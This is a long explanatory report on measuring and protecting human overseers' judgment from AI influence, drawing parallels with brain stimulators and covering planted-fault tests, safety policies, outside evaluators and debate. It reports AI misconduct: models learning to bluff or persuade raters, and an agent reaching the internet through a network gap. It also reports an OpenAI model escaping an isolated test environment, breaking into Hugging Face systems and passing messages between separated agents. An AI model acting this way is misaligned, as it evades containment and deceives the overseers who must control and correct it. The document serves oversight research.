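Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific training in two simple games. In the first, a player who is strong 90% of the time tries to avoid an attack from an opponent who wants to attack only weak players. Ordinary training taught the player to bluff when weak, while path-specific training taught it to act honestly. In the second, the player knows a number that the opponent has to guess, and the player's reward depends only on that guess. Path-specific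 training removed this reward, so the player learned nothing.

Their own solution, shielding, accepts a new policy only if a check finds no deception in it. It produced honest and useful behaviour in both games. But the check has to compare what the opponent believes with what is true in every possible situation. The designers can do this in a small game because they know the truth. Raters are most open to persuasion on questions they cannot answer themselves, so shielding would need a reliable source of correct answers there. A developer who had such a source could train on it directly.

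Part of the path-specific approach might still work if a developer held only the rater's standards fixed and let the answer change her factual beliefs. If someone could model her standards separately from her beliefs, this would remove the reward for teaching her to like confident prose. It would still reward convincing her of something false.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that single-step hacking is often easier to detect than multi-step hacking. They advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and to combine MONA with methods that help raters judge better. This is sensible where such steps exist, but in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, evaluators judged one answer at a time with the passage in front of them and still approved most of the wrong answers after the model had been trained.

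Another proposal conflicts with MONA. Liang and colleagues suggested in 2025 that raters should see the simulated consequences of following a chatbot's advice before they score it, which would make flattery less rewarding. But the raters' approval would then depend on outcomes, which is what allowed hacking to return in the loan task. Developers may have to choose between the two protections, depending on whether they worry more about persuasive answers or multi-step plans.

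The three methods could therefore solve only part of the problem for an agent that advises an analyst. MONA could keep the agent from learning to promote one measure of success in order to make the final recommendation easier to defend, but the agent could still learn whichever argument best persuades the analyst to accept the measure.

### Stimulators tuned to a patient's ratings

Ordinary clinical safeguards have no equivalent of these methods, because an ordinary stimulator does not learn from the patient's approval and so has no reward to remove. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (Lampert, Baker and colleagues, 2025) explains that in most current neuromodulation treatments, clinicians still adjust the settings after hearing from the patient.

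A device that tuned itself to a patient's ratings would need a training method that doesn't reward it for influencing the patient, and researchers have already built parts of such a device. *Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization* describes a woman with chronic pain after a stroke. Her doctors tuned a stimulator on the surface of her brain with the help of Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that used her preferences so far to choose the next settings to try. In *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives*, people with spinal cord injuries used one setting a day at home and said whether they preferred it to the previous day's. The researchers used machine learning to turn these answers into maps of preferred settings. *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson’s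 disease* suggests that a fully automated system could also use patients' preferences, which may reflect side effects that are hard to measure.

Tuning a stimulator to the patient's ratings is fairly safe when the current is unlikely to affect the patient's judgment, as with stimulation of the spinal cord. It is riskier when the current reaches parts of the brain that affect mood. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a patient who rated his own mood under several settings, on a scale where lower scores mean a better mood. He scored 51 at his usual setting and 43 after stimulation was increased on one side. When the clinicians added a contact on the other side, his score fell at once to −4. He was ecstatic, paced the room and grabbed an examiner by the leg. Back at his usual setting, he scored 46.

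An algorithm that minimised this score would have chosen the setting that made him ecstatic. Decoupled approval could not have prevented this, because the patient has to feel a setting before he can rate it, just as a rater has to read an answer. The clinicians avoided the mistake because they could see his behaviour as well as his score, and because the current was not affecting them.

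## Testing overseers with and without exposure to the AI

The clinicians could dismiss the ecstatic patient's rating partly because they could compare it with his ratings at his usual setting. Similarly, an organisation that wants to know how an AI system affects its overseers needs to compare their judgments under the system's influence with their judgments without it.

In medicine, a capacity assessment tests whether a patient can decide at all, and the on/off check tests whether she decides the same way with her stimulator on and off. For an overseer, the ability that matters is finding faults. Exposure to the AI has a threshold effect if it moves her above or below the catch rate her job requires. It has a supra-threshold effect if she still catches enough faults but exposure changes which of several defensible options she approves.

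### A capacity assessment for overseers

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a list by Sterz and colleagues that is the closest thing to a legal test of capacity for overseers. To be effective, an overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of herself (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and want to do the job properly.

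A clinician can assess capacity largely by talking to the patient, but an overseer could satisfy an interviewer on all four conditions and still fail when she does the work. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants had the expertise to check the grading but not enough time to use it. They often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

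The assessment therefore has to take place under working conditions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives organisations a way to measure each condition for effective review. The measure of competence is the share of planted faults that a reviewer catches unaided, and the measure of time is how long reviews take compared with how long reviewers have. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also calls for explicit tests of reviewing power to replace the bare claim that a human is in the loop.

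The law presumes that adult patients have capacity, and Meier and D'Sa insist that having a stimulator is not enough to rebut this, because the opposite presumption would threaten patients' autonomy. There is less reason to presume that an overseer is competent, since she judges on behalf of other people. But someone has to choose the minimum catch rate, which should depend on the harm a missed fault could do. A reviewer might qualify to approve changes to a website but not to a drug-dosing program.

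### Five designs

Organisations can measure influence on overseers in at least five ways.

| Design | Threshold effects | Supra-threshold effects |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgment before the overseer sees the AI's view | Only if the right answer is known | Yes, for influence from that piece of advice |
| Give the same item to an unexposed overseer | Only if the right answer is known | Yes |
| Randomise which option the AI argues for | No | Yes |
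| Repeat the judgment after a break | Only if the right answer is known and the ability recovers | Yes, if the influence fades |
| Plant outputs with known faults | Yes | Only a change in strictness |

The easiest design is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends this, along with tracking how often the two differ. The share of reviewers who then switch to the AI's answer is a rough measure of its influence. Some people change their minds on a second look anyway, so a comparison group should get the second look without the AI's recommendation. Writing an answer down may also make people defend it, which would reduce the influence the design is meant to measure. The design also requires that overseers make their judgment before the AI influences them, and if an agent has already chosen the data and written the plan, there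 is little left for them to judge beforehand.

An overseer who has not been exposed to the AI avoids this problem. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), which aimed for 250 participants, used a version of this approach. Each clinician received AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case, which showed how clinicians decided unaided. *Beyond Black Boxes* kept a whole group away from AI while others developed a business strategy with either a general AI assistant or a system of several agents. Both AI groups became more confident and expected more success than the group without AI. Expert ratings showed that the general assistant modestly improved the strategies. The system of agents did not improve them on average, though it helped experienced managers. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not have seen that confidence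 rose even where average quality did not.

Two people can disagree about an item for reasons unrelated to AI, so comparing an exposed overseer's verdict with one unexposed colleague's is weak evidence of the AI's influence. The comparison becomes informative when it covers many items and people are randomly assigned to be exposed or not.

Researchers can measure an AI's influence on overseers by randomising which option it favours, without knowing the right answer or having an unexposed person for comparison. Herdagdelen and colleagues used this method in the Anthropic trial, where experts chose the option the AI was assigned to favour 86% of the time. A moderately sized study can also detect much weaker influence. If 60% of overseers chose an option when the AI argued for it and 40% when the AI argued against it, about 94 independent decisions in each condition would usually be enough to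 detect the difference. However, the design misses any influence that both versions of the AI share. For example, if both present the same two options, it cannot show that an unaided analyst would have thought of a third.

### Planted faults

Planting faults is routine in some kinds of security work. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images and measures how often the screeners notice them. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors in a similar way. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research has inserted failures of varying severity into records of real agents' work to find out what monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. But nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

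Research on human reviewers is also limited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most controlled oversight studies for using artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, so their catch rates may not hold in ordinary work.

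*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgment in science, describes how to plant a fault. Someone establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces a single known error. The protocol then compares answers given under neutral instructions with those given under explicit instructions to audit. This comparison could show why overseers miss a fault. A reviewer who finds it only when told to audit has the ability but wasn't using it, while one who still misses it may lack the ability.

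The test also has to include sound outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of faults and wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs. After months with an AI system she catches 70%. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures her ability to tell the two apart as

d′ = z(share of faults rejected) − z(share of sound outputs rejected)

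where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. She started at about 2.1. If she still wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs, d′ has fallen to 1.8 and she has become worse at recognising faults. If she now wrongly rejects only 5%, d′ is still slightly above 2.1, and she has become more lenient without losing ability. A lower catch rate can therefore come from lost skill or from changed standards, which call for different remedies.

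Planted faults can also be easier to catch than real ones. When a tester adds a fault to a working program, the accompanying explanation still describes the original. A system trained on approval may present its own faulty work much more persuasively, as happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Testers could reduce this gap by reusing the system's past mistakes and the arguments it gave for them.

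*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track the faults that surface in AI-generated work after review, including their severity and how long they took to surface. This method uses real faults rather than planted ones, but it counts only those that somebody eventually finds. If reviewers catch 80 faults and another 20 surface later, the catch rate appears to be 80%. If 20 more never surface, the true rate is 67%.

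### How many faults it takes

To compare a catch rate p₁ without exposure and p₂ with it, the number of planted faults needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the squared term is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.16 + 0.21 = 0.37, and the denominator is 0.01. Each condition therefore needs about 290 faults.

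| Fall in catch rate | Planted faults needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 80% to 50% | about 36 |
| 80% to 60% | about 79 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |

Halving the difference to be detected between exposed and unexposed overseers roughly quadruples the sample size needed. A small team can therefore detect a collapse in its reviewers' judgment fairly quickly, but not a gradual decline.

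The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, but verdicts from the same careless overseer are not. If each overseer judges m planted faults, and a share ρ of the variation in verdicts comes from differences between overseers, the required number of faults is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 29 faults each and ρ = 0.1, this factor is 3.8, so the test needs about 1,100 faults and 38 overseers in each condition instead of 290 faults and ten overseers. The sepsis researchers allowed for values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.4 in planning their study. Giving each overseer fewer faults reduces the total number of faults needed but requires more overseers.

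The planted faults must be spread among ordinary outputs, because overseers who come across one every few minutes will probably look harder than usual. If one output in 50 contains a planted fault, overseers in each condition must review 14,500 outputs to cover 290 faults. A large company could spread that over several months of normal work, but a hospital department with three reviewers would have to pool its results with other hospitals.

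### Effects that build up

A single comparison can give the wrong answer if the AI's influence changes with use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They define four effects, which are easiest to see with invented catch rates measured on the same day:

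| Overseer's history | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Never had the AI's advice | 80% |
| Has it today for the first time | 84% |
| Has had it on every case for months | 72% |
| Had it for months, but not today | 70% |

The immediate effect is the difference between first-time users and people who never had advice. Here it is a gain of 4 points, so a one-day trial would have shown an improvement. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and first-time users, a loss of 12. The global effect is the sum of these two, a loss of 8. The "skilling" effect is the difference between people who have just lost the advice and people who never had it, a loss of 10.

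The skilling effect is the closest equivalent to a clinical test with the stimulator switched off, but it compares exposed overseers with other people who were never exposed. A negative value means that exposure has left overseers less able to judge alone. An Anthropic trial measured something similar. UT Austin's *What Anthropic's Coding Study Should Make Every IT Leader Think Twice* reports that AI assistance lowered junior developers' mastery of coding by 17 percentage points, though how much they learned depended on how they used the AI. Because the developers were at an early stage, the figure may reflect skill they failed to acquire more than skill they lost. Anthropic connects the question to oversight because people need such skills to catch an AI system's errors.

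To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some overseers to have advice throughout, some never to have it, some to start at different times and some to stop at different times. With one decision in each of T periods, this design needs at least 2T people to put one in each group. A study of 12 periods would need at least 24 people, and far more for precise estimates.

A common alternative is to switch advice on and off at random from case to case, but this gives biased results when exposure has lasting effects. Suppose that overseers approve 20% of faulty outputs without the AI's advice and 25% when first given it, and that the advised rate rises in proportion to the share of recent cases on which they had advice, reaching 45% under full deployment. In a trial that shows advice on half the cases, they would approve 35% of faulty outputs when advised. The trial would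 measure an effect of 15 points instead of 25. The sepsis study's unaided case has a related weakness, because clinicians had already seen the AI's advice on other cases unless the unaided one came first.

Wang and Baiocchi have compared these designs in theory and in simulations, but have not yet run such a trial on overseers. They also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. A chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks breaks this assumption. So does one that is retrained on the overseers' own approvals, which is the most important case for this report.

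### Judgment that drifts anyway

People's judgments change over time even if nobody is trying to influence them. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. They did not know that the human-written idea would be the same both times.

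The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise could be due to chance. The clearer finding is how much each person's ratings varied. Agreement between a person's two ratings was 0.59 on a correlation-like measure where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's rating of one idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that their opinion had changed. Repeating an on/off check on a single item would therefore reveal very little about one overseer. Averaging over four repeated items would halve this 4.4-point threshold if the errors were independent.

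Between the two occasions, the researchers tuned an AI evaluator to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the second set of ideas. The new AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the score of the unchanged human idea rose by more. Subtracting each person's own drift turned the gain into a loss of 0.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement was not real. The data are less conclusive, because the interval around the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes a gain of 0.29. Either way, their advice to include repeated control items in every round of evaluation is sound.

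Repeated items can show that raters' standards have moved, but not why. Everyone in the study also rated AI-generated ideas, and seeing them may have changed what people thought of the repeated human idea. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from other causes, such as growing familiarity with the rating form. A group that rated only human ideas could have helped separate them.

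For the same reason, a company needs a control group to attribute a fall in its reviewers' catch rate to an AI system. If exposed reviewers go from 80% to 70% while unexposed ones go from 80% to 76%, exposure accounts for 6 of the 10 points. A 6-point difference is harder to detect than a 10-point one. Even if reviewers were randomly assigned to exposure, so that comparing the groups at the end is enough, the test would need about 860 planted faults per group instead of 290.

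### Nothing to switch off

A stimulator's mental effects mostly wear off within hours, but an argument that an overseer has learned from an AI system stays with her after she stops using it. If an agent has convinced her that yield per hectare is the right measure of success, she will probably choose it again tomorrow without the agent. Her two answers would then match, so an on/off check would wrongly indicate that the agent had not influenced her.

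Stimulation has a mild form of this problem too. Meier and D'Sa point out that switching a device on or off can never fully return a patient to her previous condition, because she remembers what she thought and felt in between. Her memories complicate the comparison, but switching the device off still removes the current. Taking the AI away from an overseer does not remove its influence, because the influence is in what she remembers.

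A longer break does not help much. The persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded after five to ten months. No organisation can wait that long for a second opinion, and the overseer would have read and heard much else by then. A break is still useful for finding influences that depend on the situation, such as fatigue, time pressure or the momentum of a long conversation.

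Researchers can test overseers on a fixed set of cases before their first contact with a system, which gives a baseline that later exposure cannot alter. They can then repeat the test months later and compare the answers, using a control group to allow for drift. Another approach is to randomly assign which side the AI argues for with each overseer. Each overseer then hears the case for only one side, and researchers compare different people, so they don't have to wait for the effects of earlier exposure to fade.

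### Running out of unexposed people

Control groups become harder to find as AI use spreads. An analyst may never have seen a particular agent's work on a farming programme but use the same model every day for other projects. She counts as unexposed for the farming programme, but she may already share the model's general preferences.

Comparing exposed and unexposed overseers understates an AI system's influence if some of the unexposed group have already picked up its preferences elsewhere. Suppose that 86% of exposed analysts choose the method the system prefers, and that half of analysts would choose it if the system did not exist. The true difference is 36 points. If 60% of the supposedly unexposed group have already picked up the preference and choose the method 86% of the time, about 72% of the whole group chooses it, and the measured difference falls to 14 points. If everyone in that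 group has picked up the preference, the measured difference is zero.

People who still avoid AI are a poor substitute because they may differ from other overseers in age, training or attitude. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Anthropic trial, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The analysts without AI also took longer, a median of 90 minutes against 65. But 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that only 11 people worked without AI, all by choice. The percentages correspond to about 6 of 11 analyses and 3 of 50, and some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who declined AI and those who used it.

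### When the overseer cannot judge alone

Even so, if much of that gap is real, the unaided analysts could not serve as a standard for the others. Leentjens and colleagues' patient was bedridden with his stimulator off, and an overseer without AI may be similarly unable to do the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) had 20 professionals use the same agent to complete a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and examined the agent's output, and they completed less of the test. The study is small, but it suggests that the people who rely most on an agent may be the least able to check its work unaided.

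Taking away the AI's help can therefore produce its own threshold effect. Meier and D'Sa draw a parallel with opioids, which can confuse a patient so badly that she loses capacity but may also relieve severe pain enough to restore it. Clinicians have to test the patient's abilities to find out which is happening, and cannot assume that she is competent when off the drug.

Planted faults make the same test possible for overseers, because someone already knows the right answers. If an overseer catches 40% of faults alone and 70% with AI help, she should have the help, even if it also influences her. Gaube and colleagues call the most demanding form of effective oversight "synergy", in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. There are no faults to plant when a question has several defensible answers. If her aided and unaided answers to such a question differ,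 the AI may have persuaded her, or she may have been unable to follow the problem without it, and the comparison doesn't show which.

Unlike the Dutch patient's doctors, an organisation may find a workable setting between full exposure to the AI and none. It could let an overseer run tests, search the source documents or use a calculator while withholding the agent's recommendation and arguments. It could also give her a different AI system to check the first. That restores some of her ability to judge the agent's work, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they oversee. If both systems made the same mistake, she would reach the same wrong answer in both conditions, and the test would record no influence.

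## Rules fixed in advance and decisions by unexposed judges

If exposed overseers cannot judge reliably, an organisation can take some decisions away from them. Medicine does this with advance statements, independent tribunals and limits on patients' control of their settings. AI oversight has an inexact counterpart to each.

### Rules written before the model exists

A company can do the equivalent of making an advance statement by writing a rule for halting or releasing a model before the model exists. The model cannot have influenced the people who wrote the rule, though they may have used earlier models to draft it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of the elements that companies' policies share.

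OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because its Astra model had come close to Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the threshold, so OpenAI applied the original threshold even though it had become inconvenient.

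In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model during research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, says that a model must pass a safety review, which also covers its safeguards, before each move to the next stage. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

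The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, but it can take much longer for someone to give it. On 20 September, an agent in training used a gap in its network controls to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. Under the current rule, a job stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so nobody has to be convinced first.

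| Rule | Trigger | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automatic stop | Monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet | Nothing before the stop |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | A model has a specified dangerous capability | Whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether the safeguards are |
| Anthropic's former pause commitment | A model nears the next capability level without adequate safeguards | How capable the model is, and what counts as adequate |

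A rule fixed in advance protects best when software can detect the trigger and a false alarm does little harm. Decisions about whether to release a model rarely meet either condition. The people who interpret the evidence have often worked with the model for months, and a rule written in advance doesn't remove any influence the model has had on their judgment.

### A rule revised by the people it bound

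A company can usually rewrite its rule at any time, whereas a patient who has lost capacity cannot withdraw his advance statement, and his doctors hold a copy.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reports that more flexible responses replaced it, and that a board member described the earlier approach as tying the company "to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens safely. This worked because the sailors had orders to ignore him if he asked to be released, whereas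 Anthropic had no one in that role.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and given priority to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. An executive, quoted by Semafor, added that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". These reasons are commercial, political and scientific, and there is no evidence that an AI system influenced the decision. The case is still relevant because a rule that its makers can drop under ordinary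 pressure would also fail if a model persuaded them to drop it.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted. In Anthropic's defence, it retreated from the pledge openly, which at least lets outsiders object. Anthropic says it considered keeping the pledge and defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

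The new policy relies on public goals that Anthropic grades itself against, and on risk reports every three to six months. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause while its safeguards held. Based on its own evidence, OpenAI halted some training for two weeks that month and stopped training its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. Discretion can therefore lead to caution as well as laxity, but both companies were judging their own models.

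### When a rule should give way

A rule that nobody can change preserves the mistakes made in writing it, much as scoring by a person's initial preferences preserves that person's mistakes. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain its strongest models and added monitoring. If an unchangeable rule had made isolation the only safeguard, OpenAI could not have made that correction.

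The choice between a fixed rule and a revisable one depends on which mistake is likelier and which costs more. Let q be the chance that a rule is mistaken, D the cost of obeying a mistaken rule and H the cost of dropping a sound one. Let r be the chance that the people in charge drop the rule even though it is sound. If they always correct mistaken rules, the expected costs are:

never revising: q × D

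revising freely: (1 − q) × r × H

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 20%, r is 30%, D is 1 and H is 2. The expected loss is then 0.20 from never revising and 0.48 from revising freely. A panel that corrected 80% of mistaken rules and dropped 5% of sound ones would have an expected loss of 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, lower than either. A model that makes its overseers more trusting raises r, so the case against letting them revise the rules grows with the model's influence on them.

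It should therefore be easier and faster to tighten a rule than to loosen one. The company should publish the proposed wording and its reasons before a looser rule takes effect, and any model already in development should stay under the old rule. Otherwise the company can change the threshold just as a model reaches it. The change should also need approval from people who have not worked with the model and do not profit from its release. Someone outside the company also needs the power to enforce the rule.

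Anthropic's practice meets part of this standard. It lists marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, all released within about three months of version 3.0, but none for version 3.0 itself, which made the largest change. So much of that version's text was new that a comparison might have been hard to read. California's SB 53 adds some outside enforcement by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation. But SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a looser rule only after it has taken effect.

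### Limits on who may change the settings

Clinicians who let patients adjust a stimulator first set a safe range. A similar rule for AI would limit who may widen an agent's permissions, switch off its monitoring or change its training. For example, an ordinary user who has come to trust a coding agent may want to remove the approval step, but she is a poor judge of whether to do so if she trusts the agent because of its manner.

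OpenAI applies such limits to its own staff. 日本時事新聞 reports that employees who use its coding agent, Codex, must normally keep a check turned on that identifies risky actions and refers them back to the user. A system called Control Room also acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it can stop a job even if the researcher's program has no off switch. If Control Room fails, research models stop producing output.

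An AI agent, unlike a stimulator, may try to get around its limits. During the July incident, OpenAI's model used files on an internal software service to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separated, and it reached the internet through the same service. Limits must therefore bind the system as well as the person. The person who can relax them is an obvious target for persuasion, so it would help to require consent from a second person who has not been talking to the agent.

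### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators are the closest AI equivalent of the mental health tribunal that had to approve deep brain stimulation for depression in Australia. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would place assessors inside the company.

Their access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.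 OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The restrictions matter because an honest assessor who sees only what the company selects can still reach the company's conclusion. Wider access creates a different problem, because an assessor who spends months with a model's outputs becomes an exposed overseer, whereas a tribunal can read a patient's records without being stimulated. Independence from the company doesn't guarantee independence from the model, and a sound arrangement needs both. One team could examine the model closely and pass its raw results to another that has never used it.

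Assessors also depend on insiders willing to tell them where to look. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI's decision to dismiss them has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and weakened accountability to third parties. This is one side of a dispute, but Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, so an outside assessor did lose an insider it had worked with. The field is also small, and people move between assessors and developers. Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

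Anthropic also plans to have outside experts review its risk reports. These experts have no major conflicts of interest and see the text with few or no redactions. When Anthropic announced the policy, none of its models yet required such a review, though it had begun pilots. The reviewers publish their criticism, which can embarrass the company, but the announcement does not give them the power to block a release, a power the mental health tribunal had.

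### Separate roles, same model

A company can also separate the employees who work with a model from those who approve it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These separate roles don't prevent exposure to the model, because employees use it in their ordinary work before a public release, partly to inform the release decision. Their experience is useful evidence, but using the model could also bias the people who weigh that evidence in its favor. The company could ask a few members of the advisory group not to use the model until they have voted.

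Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. An unexposed reviewer would be in that position if exposed managers could overrule them.

Separation fails if everyone relies on the same model. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. But if both work from the same AI-written summary, which omits 15% of the faults, and each still misses 20% overall, about 15.3% get past both. Adding a third reviewer with the same summary lowers this only to about 15%, because no reader can find a fault that the summary omits.

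Companies already depend on AI for much of this work. OpenAI uses its strongest models to test its containment, and AI agents work alongside people to investigate misuse after release. Anthropic aims to have AI search its development records for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. This is reasonable because no human team could read everything, but it means that human reviewers see what an AI system has selected. They can limit the effect of that selection by reading a random sample of the original records before any summary.

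### AI critics and debate

AI can also help a human judge by arguing against another AI. A critic model points out faults in an output. In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested critics that OpenAI had trained to review code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and on naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred their critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

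In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), people judged answers to questions about stories they could not read. Two models that could read the story argued for different answers, using quotations that a program checked against the text. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, apparently because persuasive skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest side.

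*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with advice from a single model that argued for a randomly assigned answer. They also did better with debate than unaided when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not, but results of this comparison were mixed on other tasks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already had strong views about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by about 10 points more than a single adviser did, with a gain of about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and 5 for sceptics.

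This help can itself influence the overseer. A critic that invents a bug can mislead a reviewer who would have been right alone, and a judge who hears two AI systems is exposed to more AI influence than one who hears none. But in a debate, each system gains by exposing the other's tricks, a check that a lone adviser doesn't face. An organisation can also plant faults to test whether the help improves an overseer's judgment.

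That test does not help with a question like the farming analysts' choice of a measure of success. Through debate, each analyst would at least have seen the case for the other option, but the result could not establish which choice was better, because the winner might only be the better arguer. Two copies of one model may also share an assumption that neither challenges. Debate is therefore a good way to help a judge, but it is a poor substitute for using an unexposed one.

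### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act addresses over-reliance in Article 14 and manipulation in Article 5. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on its output), disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, the Act generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately.

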